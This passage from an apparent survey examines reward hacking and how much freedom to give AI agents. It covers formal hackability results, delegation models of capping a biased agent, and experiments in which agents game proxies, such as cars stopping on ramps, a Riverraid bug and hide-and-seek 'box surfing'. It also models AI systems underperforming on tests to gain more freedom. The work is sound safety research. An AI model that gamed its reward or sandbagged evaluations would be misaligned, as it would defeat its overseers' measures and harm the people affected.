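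If an agent can still randomise freely among the actions that remain after some are deleted, the theorem applies to the smaller environment too. The restriction therefore has to remove every choice on which the proxy and the true objective disagree. Limiting a robot to cleaning the attic or doing nothing meets this condition, because its proxy score then always equals its true value. Its best true value is 1, the same as under the one-room limit, but the guarantee now holds even if the robot randomises.

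### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues argue that if the true objective is people's broader values, a reward for a narrow task is only a proxy for it. The two rank policies differently, so the proxy is hackable on the set of all policies. They suggest that a reward function must therefore encode broad human values or risk hacking. They think encoding those values may be intractable, and that alternatives such as training agents to imitate people or constraining agents' actions may be more promising. They also recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deploying it.

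They rightly warn against drawing strong conclusions from this argument. It applies equally to a reward for tidying one desk and a reward for running a country's power grid, since both leave out most of what people value. It shows only that some reversal exists, not how much damage the agent could do, so it does not undermine the case for bounded tasks.

### Finite sets of policies

The results are more encouraging if the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as all the policies that never randomise in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true objective on such a list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every objective either ranks the policies in order along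 the line, ranks them in reverse, or scores them all equally, so a proxy must be equivalent, hackable or trivial. Any set of two policies fails the condition, because two points always lie on a line. Three policies are enough if their visit counts form a triangle.

To prove the theorem, Skalse and colleagues start with the true objective and gradually change it into its opposite. At some point the ranking of two policies has to flip, and just before it does, they have equal scores. Stopping at the first such tie gives a proxy that no longer distinguishes those two policies but has not reversed any pair. For instance, if the true objective ranks A above B and B above C, the proxy might rank A first and score B and C equally. The added condition ensures the path can avoid objectives that score every policy the same.

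Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a "simplification" if it ties some policies that the true objective ranks differently but otherwise keeps the true ranking, including any ties. They studied a small environment with two states, two actions and four policies that never randomise. The policies have 24 possible strict rankings, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can tie without forcing all four to tie. Restricting an agent to a less varied set of policies generally creates more safe ways to simplify its objective.

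But the existence of some safe proxy doesn't make a given proxy safe. The eight choices in the cleaning table form a finite set with a safe proxy, [1, 1, 0], but that doesn't help an owner who wrote [1, 0, 0]. The method in the proof doesn't help the owner either, because it starts from the true objective. A safe proxy can also be of limited use, since [1, 1, 0] gives the robot the same score whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

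A guarantee for a particular proxy may cover very few policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a proxy by asking people to compare the behaviour of an agent that optimises it with that of a reference policy. They prove that once the optimised policy stops changing, the repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the optimised one and the reference. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that people's comparisons contain no errors.

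With only two policies in the set, this guarantee means the optimised policy is at least as good as the reference. It does not cover other policies that further training might find. In their simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, longer training on the repaired proxy gave equal or better results, but in a simulation of insulin dosing it eventually made results worse.

### Adding options can reduce the harm

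Adding policies to a set can't make a hackable proxy unhackable, because the set still contains the pair of policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. For the same reason, removing policies can't make an unhackable proxy hackable. However, an agent with fewer options doesn't always do less harm, because the harm depends on which policy it ends up following, and a new option can replace a bad policy with a better one.

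The following invented numbers illustrate this. A designer makes three options available one after another, and the agent always chooses the one with the highest proxy score.

| Options available (proxy score, true value) | Agent's choice | True value obtained | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 5) | A | 5 | No |
| A (5, 5) and B (7, 2) | B | 2 | Yes |
| A (5, 5), B (7, 2) and C (9, 8) | C | 8 | Yes |

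Adding B reduces the true value from 5 to 2, and adding C then raises it to 8. The proxy is still hackable after C is added because the set still contains A and B. If the designer bans C because it looks too powerful, the agent goes back to B and the true value falls to 2. If the designer bans B instead, the agent still chooses C, and the proxy becomes unhackable on A and C.

The illustration shows that more freedom can help, but not how often it does. Experiments that give trained agents finer control over their actions provide better evidence of how often. Marklund and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about capability. In their model of catastrophic objectives, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, even though the objective is still wrong.

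### How large and how likely are the reversals?

Hackability is a worst-case property, so one tiny reversal between two policies makes a proxy hackable even if no agent would ever adopt either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They note, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy that did so might score badly on a dishwashing proxy but have enormous true value, and this reversal would make the proxy hackable without posing any practical danger.

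They are more worried about simple policies with low proxy scores and high true values, because an agent might find one early in training and then abandon it for a worse one. They suggest that later definitions could ignore reversals below a certain size, or weight reversals by how likely they are to occur during training.

How likely training is to encounter an error depends partly on where it starts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with rewards, which gradually makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. They proved, in a simplified model with a single prompt, that if a proxy is wrong only about outputs that are very unlikely at the start, training follows almost the same course as it would with the true reward. For the guarantee to hold over longer training, the starting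 probability of those outputs must be exponentially smaller.

Some errors in a proxy reward can help training. If a mediocre answer is more likely than the best answer at the start, training on the true reward can stall around the mediocre one for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre answer too low can prevent this. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, such a proxy is hackable on the set of all randomised policies, although it leads to faster improvement than the true reward.

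In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the worst-case test with a comparison to ordinary behaviour. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it can achieve less true reward than the base policy.

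In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving. But self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the ramps onto a highway, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward fell far below what human driving achieved.

If we apply their threshold to the invented options and take A as the base policy, choosing B is reward hacking but choosing C is not. Adding C therefore removes the problem, whereas under Skalse and colleagues' definition adding an option can never do so. This comparison is more informative for a designer who wants to know whether a restriction improves the outcome, but it depends on having a sensible base policy.

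Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's and is 0 when they are identical. If the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r

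where each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If D is 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If D is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so the policy could be worse than the base policy. Unlike the results for finite sets, this guarantee allows randomised policies and applies to any proxy with the required correlation. But to use it, a designer has to estimate how well the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary situations.

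Because unhackable proxies are so rare, Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone optimising a reward function has to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimisation itself.

### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent with a correct objective can still choose badly if its world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, is faulty. Robot controllers trained in simulation regularly rely on physics that does not hold in the real world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to this problem. A world model is exploitable on a policy set if, for some pair of policies in the set, the one that does better in the model does worse in reality. The reward function is the same in the model and in reality, and only the effects of actions differ.

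The negative result also holds for world models. If a policy set contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does or one of the two rankings treats all the policies as equal. Sets of nearly optimal policies and sets of nearly deterministic policies again meet this condition. The proof needed a new method because value is linear in rewards but not in the probabilities that make up a world model. The new method compares how small changes to a policy affect its value in the model and in reality. Unless the two values always respond in matching directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

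When the set of policies is finite, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy are not enough to guarantee an unexploitable world model that ranks the policies differently from reality. In a counterexample with two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in only one, and the third earns nothing. Every possible world model ranks them in that order, so none ranks them differently from reality.

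This failure is odd because exploitation is impossible in that task. The counterexample rules out a general theorem of the same form, but it does not show that finite sets are dangerous. The paper leaves open whether other conditions could provide a guarantee.

Shortening the planning horizon does provide one, if the designer can tolerate small mistakes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and we ignore a reversal unless the model and reality each favour their preferred policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of outcomes after an action. On every policy set, the agent is safe from larger reversals as long as its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no greater than

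H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, a δ of 0.01 gives an H of 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101 steps, so cutting the model's error to a hundredth lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

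## How does the best amount of freedom depend on how wrong the objective is?

In the standard economic model of delegation, the best amount of freedom shrinks steadily as the agent's objective moves away from the designer's, and it reaches zero once the two objectives are far enough apart. A small error in the objective justifies only loose limits, which bring little benefit. Another model, about workers with several duties, implies that employers should restrict workers most when their performance is hard to measure. Economists developed both models to study the relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it, and recent papers have applied them to AI.

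### The best cap for a biased agent

The economist Bengt Holmstrom introduced the delegation problem in 1977. In it, an agent knows more than the principal about the right decision but wants a somewhat different result. The principal can't tie payments to the decision and therefore can only choose which decisions to permit.

Suppose an AI agent buys server capacity for a website each day. The capacity the site needs, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent learns it. If the agent buys an amount a, the designer's loss is (a − θ)². The agent's objective puts too much weight on outages, so the agent instead minimises (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when it buys b more than the site needs.

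The bias b measures how far the proxy is from the true objective. It doesn't have to come from the agent's own aims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although designers can still give them a faulty or incomplete objective.

With full freedom, the agent always buys θ + b, and the designer loses b². With no freedom, the designer fixes the purchase at 1/2, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the bias. A cap is a compromise. The agent may buy any amount up to c, so it buys θ + b when that is below c and buys c otherwise. If c is at least b, the expected loss is

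L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term comes from the days when θ is below c − b, so the cap makes no difference and the error is exactly b. The other two terms come from the remaining days, when the agent buys c. As the cap rises, the expected loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive for caps just above it, so the best cap is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

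| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the agent's knowledge no longer helps the designer, because the best cap is so low that the agent always buys 0.5. At any smaller bias, some freedom is better than none. A designer who considers only full freedom and no freedom would give full freedom up to a bias of about 0.29 and none above it. At a bias of 0.3, this designer would fix the purchase and lose 0.083, while a cap would reduce the loss to 0.054.

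The best cap reduces the expected loss by 4b³/3 compared with full freedom, so its benefit grows with the cube of the bias b. This is 13 percent of the loss when b is 0.1 and 40 percent when b is 0.3. A badly chosen cap can easily be worse than full freedom. If the designer sets the cap at 0.7 because they think the bias is 0.3, but it is really 0.1, the expected loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full freedom.

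*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a condition for the best cap that also applies when some states are more likely than others. The cap should equal the decision the principal would make knowing only that the cap binds. With a bias of 0.3, a cap of 0.7 meets this condition because it binds whenever θ is above 0.4, and the average of θ between 0.4 and 1 is 0.7. In their setting, increasing the agent's bias in every state lowers the best cap.

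### When a single cap is not the best rule

Holmstrom proved that in the server example no other set of permitted decisions does better than a cap. Later work found that this result depends on the kind of bias. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change with the state and found that a continuous range of permitted decisions was still best unless the bias was very sensitive to the state. In that case, the principal should permit only two decisions. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterised the best permitted set much more generally and found that a continuous range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

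The rule that closer agreement justifies more freedom, known as the "Ally Principle", can also fail. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) showed in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that when the number of states is finite, the rule fails for small changes in an intermediate bias. As the number of states grows, the best sets of permitted actions approach Holmstrom's. This exception may matter for software agents, whose permissions often come in a few distinct levels.

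All these models assume that the agent already knows the state. Ball and Gao studied an agent that must first spend effort to learn it, and found that the principal may want to ban some moderate decisions as well as high ones. In the server example, the designer might ban purchases close to the agent's usual guess, to give the agent more reason to check the traffic forecast. When the effort needed to learn the state is within a certain range, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the principal can then ban the agent's favourite guess without banning its own.

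### If the designer does not know the bias

A designer who knew the bias exactly would usually do better to correct the objective. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which applies this kind of model to AI, includes a case in which a monitor knows the acting system's bias and can change its reward. In the server example, a penalty of 2b per unit bought would make the agent buy exactly θ and reduce the loss to zero. A cap can't do this unless b is zero. Caps are therefore more useful to someone who doesn't know the bias or can't change what the agent optimises, such as a company using another developer's model.

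Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic delegation models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Bergemann and colleagues drop this assumption. Their designer knows only how likely each possible bias is and that none is negative. As long as no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best cap is

c = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias)

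Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so the best cap is about 0.776, slightly tighter than the best cap of 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2. The expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.050 under full freedom. If the designer could learn the bias and set the cap to match, the expected loss would be 0.031, so in this example a single cap achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. With the less biased agent, however, the loss is slightly higher under the single cap than under full freedom (0.0108 instead of 0.010).

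Even here, a rough correction to the objective would do better than the cap. A penalty of 0.4 per unit bought would lower both agents' purchases by 0.2, so one would buy 0.1 too little and the other 0.1 too much, for an expected loss of 0.010. But this works only because the error is a simple shift in a known direction. A correction like this would not help if the objective left out something the designer never thought of.

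Bergemann and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, the designer can't do better than a single cap by asking the agent about its bias and offering different permissions depending on the answer. The designer would like to give a more biased agent less freedom, but that agent could claim to be less biased.

Capability tests can help if they also reveal something about bias. Bergemann and colleagues model a company that tests an AI system before setting its permissions, assuming that systems can underperform on purpose but can't score above their true capability. If stronger systems are less biased, the ideal cap on freedom is looser for higher scores, so no system gains by underperforming. The company then does as well as if it knew each system's capability and bias. If stronger systems are more biased, the ideal cap is tighter for higher scores, so a strong system would underperform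 to get more freedom. The best policy is then to give every system the same cap, which makes the test unnecessary.

A cap works well in these examples partly because even a biased agent generally buys more when the site needs more. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI whose objective may be to cause harm. A designer decides which patient attributes to give the AI before it advises on who needs treatment. Each correct treatment counts as +1 and each unnecessary one as −1. The designer can check the AI's report against known treatment statistics, but these don't show how the new attributes relate to patients' needs.

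Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the designer would otherwise treat nobody. If the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1 percent of patients, it can cause at most that 1 percent to be treated unnecessarily. With an attribute that singles out 25 percent, the AI might identify exactly the right patients, for an average payoff of 0.25 per patient, or exactly the wrong ones, for a payoff of −0.25. Benefit and harm grow at the same rate, so giving the AI partial information has no advantage. A designer who puts more weight on the best case should give the AI full information, and one who puts more weight on the worst case should give it none. Partial information can be best only in groups where between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment.

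Herrmann and colleagues prove that letting an agent decide any problem requires nearly perfect alignment, whereas delegating a limited class of problems can be rational even if the agent is moderately misaligned. They also count the agent's "reach", the acts available to it, as a possible benefit. In one example, a person can open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs, but an agent can also open two boxes that always pay, so hiring the agent is worthwhile even for a moderate fee. But greater reach can give an agent access to much worse options, so the principal has to estimate which problems the agent will face.

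### Restrictions as a substitute for measurement

Delegation theory treats the error in an objective as a shift in one direction. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied objectives that measure some duties and miss others, which is closer to low coverage. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and concentrate on the basic skills tested.

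In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal pays a fixed wage plus a commission on whatever can be measured. The burden on the agent depends only on its total effort, so effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. The agent will do some work without any commission and doesn't mind how it divides that work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can easily measure delay, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, any bonus for speed is harmful, because the contractor will put all available effort into speed. The best contract then has a fixed price, even though punctuality can be measured well.

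Employers can also ban competing activities. In this part of the model, an employee can spend time on the firm's work or on personal activities such as phone calls. The firm can ban a personal activity but can't limit how much time the employee spends on it. The firm considers the employee's enjoyment because it can pay a lower fixed wage for a more pleasant job. It should allow an activity only if the time the employee would choose to spend on it is worth more to the employee than the same time spent on work would be worth to the firm.

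For example, suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the firm, and t hours of personal calls are worth 16t − 4t² to the employee. At a commission of 8 per hour of work, the employee makes calls for one hour, at which point further calls are worth only 8 per hour. The calls are worth 12 to the employee and cost the firm 10, so the firm should allow them. At a commission of 2, the employee makes calls for 1.75 hours. These are worth 15.75 but cost the firm 17.5, so a ban is better.

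The best commission depends on how accurately the firm can measure the work. When measurements are noisy, a high commission makes pay depend on luck, and a cautious employee will want compensation for the risk. The firm therefore lowers the commission as measurement gets worse. The employee then has less reason to work, so the firm bans more activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that constraints are substitutes for performance incentives, and see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

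Research on electronics firms, cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, provides some evidence for this. The firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when individual sales were hard to measure. This may be because a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling competitors' products. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employees paid a fixed wage take better care of long-term assets such as customer loyalty, so the evidence doesn't clearly show that restrictions were the reason.

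The model supports giving an AI agent less freedom when its objective measures performance poorly, but specification gaming differs from the employee's phone calls in an important way. The calls take time away from work without affecting the measured result, whereas gaming raises it. A higher commission therefore discourages phone calls but encourages falsifying sales records. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. A larger bonus would have given her more reason to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to combine strong rewards with more freedom could therefore backfire when some of the permitted actions can corrupt the measure.

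Both this model and delegation theory also assume that limits hold. In the model, the server agent never finds a way to exceed its cap, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that banning an activity is easier than monitoring how much of it someone does. If an AI agent has more freedom in practice than its rules allow, the calculated limit may not be the one it actually faces.

### Does adding tools make an objective less complete?

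Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and argue that giving them more tools makes gaming worse. They start from five axioms. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. The evaluation covers only K of them. The agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. The fifth axiom is that the number of quality dimensions grows at least as fast as the number of pairs of tools.

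Let w be how much the designer values a dimension and r how strongly the evaluation rewards it. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang define a "distortion index" as the weight the agent effectively gives to a dimension divided by the weight it should have:

D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension

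D = 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension

Because r is always positive, unmeasured dimensions have the lowest index. Wang and Huang state in Proposition 1 that the agent puts too little effort into these dimensions and that the overall result is worse than the best possible. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, only one is measured, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation gives the measured dimension its correct weight. The index is then 1 for the measured dimension and 0.5 for the other. If quality is the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the index. An agent with 10 units of effort therefore spends 8 on the measured dimension and 2 on the unmeasured one, when 5 and 5 would be best. Total quality is about 5 percent below the maximum.

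Designers can often estimate the index before they deploy a system by calculating how the reward model responds to each dimension. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. If the people rating answers can't easily tell a pleasant error from an uncomfortable truth, the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the agent puts too much effort into pleasing people.

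The index ranks equally important dimensions correctly if effort is equally productive in each. But Wang and Huang are wrong to treat 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little, because effort is limited and so only the ratios between indices matter. If the measured dimension in the example had an index of 0.9, the agent would still spend about 7.6 of its 10 units on it, well above the ideal 5.

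The argument about tools begins with a formula for the smallest possible number of quality dimensions when an agent has T tools:

N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2

Each tool adds one dimension, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. The constant α is the share of pairs that interact. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation budgets won't keep up, because connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, but testing it with all the existing tools costs more with each tool added.

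Suppose half of all pairs interact and the designer can measure two dimensions per tool. The last column of the table gives the lost quality as a share of the best achievable with that many tools. It extends the earlier example, with equally important dimensions, square-root returns to effort, correct weights on everything measured and λ at 0.5.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Measured dimensions | Coverage | Quality lost |
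|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5 | 20 | 62% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 115 | 40 | 35% | 5.7% |
| 40 | 430 | 80 | 19% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 200 | 8% | 2.9% |

Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, coverage falls towards zero. They then conclude, in Proposition 2, that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage, and that hacking gets worse without limit. This conclusion relies on "the monotonicity of distortion", meaning that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which they attribute to Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 shows only that some loss exists whenever a dimension is unmeasured. It doesn't compare different levels of coverage.

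The table is a counterexample to the missing step. The share of quality lost rises and then falls, because when the evaluation covers very little, few measured dimensions draw effort away from the rest. The absolute loss keeps growing if every new dimension is as valuable as the old ones, but in this example it approaches a ceiling. Adding tools could still make gaming much worse in practice, but the proof doesn't establish this.

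The rapid growth in dimensions is also an assumption. If each tool interacted with only four others, there would be three dimensions per tool, and measuring two per tool would keep coverage at 67 percent whether the agent had 10 tools or 1,000. Wang and Huang defend their axiom by comparing tools to software modules, whose communication channels multiply in the same way. Such growth seems plausible for a few general tools, such as a command line and a web browser, that can work with almost anything. It seems less plausible for a long list of specialised tools that rarely affect one another.

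Counting dimensions also leaves out how much each one matters. If the evaluation correctly weights everything it measures, and the unmeasured dimensions contribute only 5 percent of the value of ideal work, the agent can lose at most that 5 percent by ignoring them. But one serious omission can outweigh everything measured, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In Wang and Huang's model, quality never falls below zero, so the model can't represent that kind of damage well.

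Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could judge all of an agent's work. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so coverage would be even lower. But they confuse the number of scores with what the scores measure. In their own model, the designer's true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the quality dimensions. An evaluator that calculated this sum correctly would cause no distortion. In practice, though, nobody knows how to build such an evaluator for complicated work, and adding tools probably makes it harder.

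Wang and Huang quote a former leader of the team behind the Qwen language models who shares the general worry, writing that better tools also "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". They propose testing this directly by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its work on dimensions that the evaluation ignores, but they leave this experiment for future work. It would need several toolset sizes, because comparing only two could miss a loss that rises and then falls.

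## Do trained agents game more when they have more ways to act?

Sometimes they do, but there is little direct evidence. In the clearest test, giving an agent finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the agent's true reward. Most other experiments changed how well the agent searched without changing the actions available to it. Some agents gamed their objectives with only three or four actions to choose from.

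Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did the first systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of different abilities on flawed proxies and measured the true reward separately. They used four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

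Their nine proxies had three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong importance. An ontological error captures the same idea with a different measure, such as average speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period, such as speed on highways but not on local streets. (A proxy of this last kind has low coverage, even if the task itself is wide in scope.)

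| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No |
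| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a certain model size, where the agent's behaviour also changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts "phase transitions" and worry that nobody could predict such a drop by extrapolating from smaller models. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported in full did little better than chance on at least one task.

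The proxies were not obviously bad. In most of the cases checked, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated even when the agent gamed the proxy. The only negative correlation was in a highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

Pan and colleagues varied "optimisation power", which they define as the effective search space of policies the agent has access to. It depends on model size, training time, the action space and the quality of the agent's observations. Because this definition combines action latitude with strength of search, most of their results provide little evidence about latitude alone. The results in the table come from changing the model's parameter count by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 while keeping the available actions the same.

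### The highway merge

In the merging task, self-driving cars on a ramp have to join a highway full of simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but slow down when they get close to the car in front. The agent observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets the acceleration of its own cars. This is the blocked-ramp case, in which average speed is the proxy for short commutes.

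A merging car slows the cars behind it. Small models merged anyway, slowing the highway traffic slightly, while larger models stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping them raised the average speed of all the cars, because those on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp.

Average speed, the proxy, can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on a 1,200-metre stretch of highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 cars travel at 20 metres per second and take 60 seconds. If the two stop, the other 20 travel at 24 metres per second and take 50 seconds, and the average speed over all 22 cars rises to 21.8 metres per second. But if the stopped cars wait ten minutes before they can go, the average commute rises from 60 seconds to about 105.

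The small models had the same actions available as the larger ones, so they could also have stopped their cars. The larger models gained the ability to find and carry out that policy. The case is therefore good evidence that a stronger search can make gaming worse, but it provides no evidence about the effect of having more available actions.

### Finer control of acceleration

In one of the additional tests, Pan and colleagues did change the available actions. They kept the model size fixed and rounded the traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. For instance, a choice of 0.4 becomes 0 with a step of 1 but stays at 0.4 with a step of 0.1. As the steps got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same and the true reward fell.

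Only the set of available policies changed, so the result counts against the view that the fault lies in the objective alone.

The flat proxy reward is odd, though, because it should have risen if finer control had opened up a better exploit. Instead, the agents seem to have moved between policies with similar proxy rewards but different true rewards. If each step size divides evenly into the next larger one, an agent with fine control can in principle do everything that an agent with coarse control can. In that case the best attainable true reward can't have fallen, so the drop in true reward must come from where training ended up. Rounding may also have changed the search, because large steps erase the small random variations in acceleration that an agent tries during training.

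The test also covers just one environment and one component of latitude. A car that can accelerate by 0.4 instead of only 0 or 1 has more precision, but no new kind of action, no new tool and no extra time. The result doesn't show what happens when a designer gives an agent internet access, or whether the same loss would appear in the other three simulations.

### Gaming with few actions, and ability without gaming

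The pandemic task suggests that limiting an agent to a few actions does little to prevent gaming. Each day the agent could tighten social-distancing rules by one stage, relax them or leave them alone, and there were only five stages. When the proxy left out political cost, larger models tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it also imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which the true objective penalizes for its political cost. Even with three choices a day, the agent had about 10^95 possible sequences of actions over 200 days.

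More capable agents sometimes earned more true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the true reward was the ordinary game score, while the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Both rewards rose with model size, even though the proxy discouraged destroying enemies, which earns points. Larger models steered better, survived much longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, which let them survive without flying.

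For the other Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth movement, larger models did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which the proxy and true rewards both improved. The count of five cases out of nine therefore applies to model size and might differ for other kinds of ability.

The answer also depends on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as minimizing the patient's expected cost, using average prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. By that standard the safer treatment was worse, though a patient with good insurance would probably consider it a success.

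More recent evidence on capability suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, and finds that stronger models tend to have smaller gaps between the two, although even the strongest have some. The findings may differ because a bigger network in a traffic simulation only gets better at raising its reward, while a stronger language model also gets better at working out what the programmer wanted.

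### Freedoms that simulators left open

Agents can also gain freedom that nobody meant to give them. The best-documented example is a hide-and-seek game in which hiders fled across an endless field. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents three types of action: moving, grabbing an object and locking an object in place. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while seekers received the opposite scores. Any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points as a penalty for running away.

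With that escape closed, the two teams developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, and the researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

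The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. But their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The physics allowed box surfing from the first game, but the agents needed hundreds of millions of games to learn it. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that agents trained with small batches of data never reached even the earlier stage of locking the ramps, although they had the same actions available.

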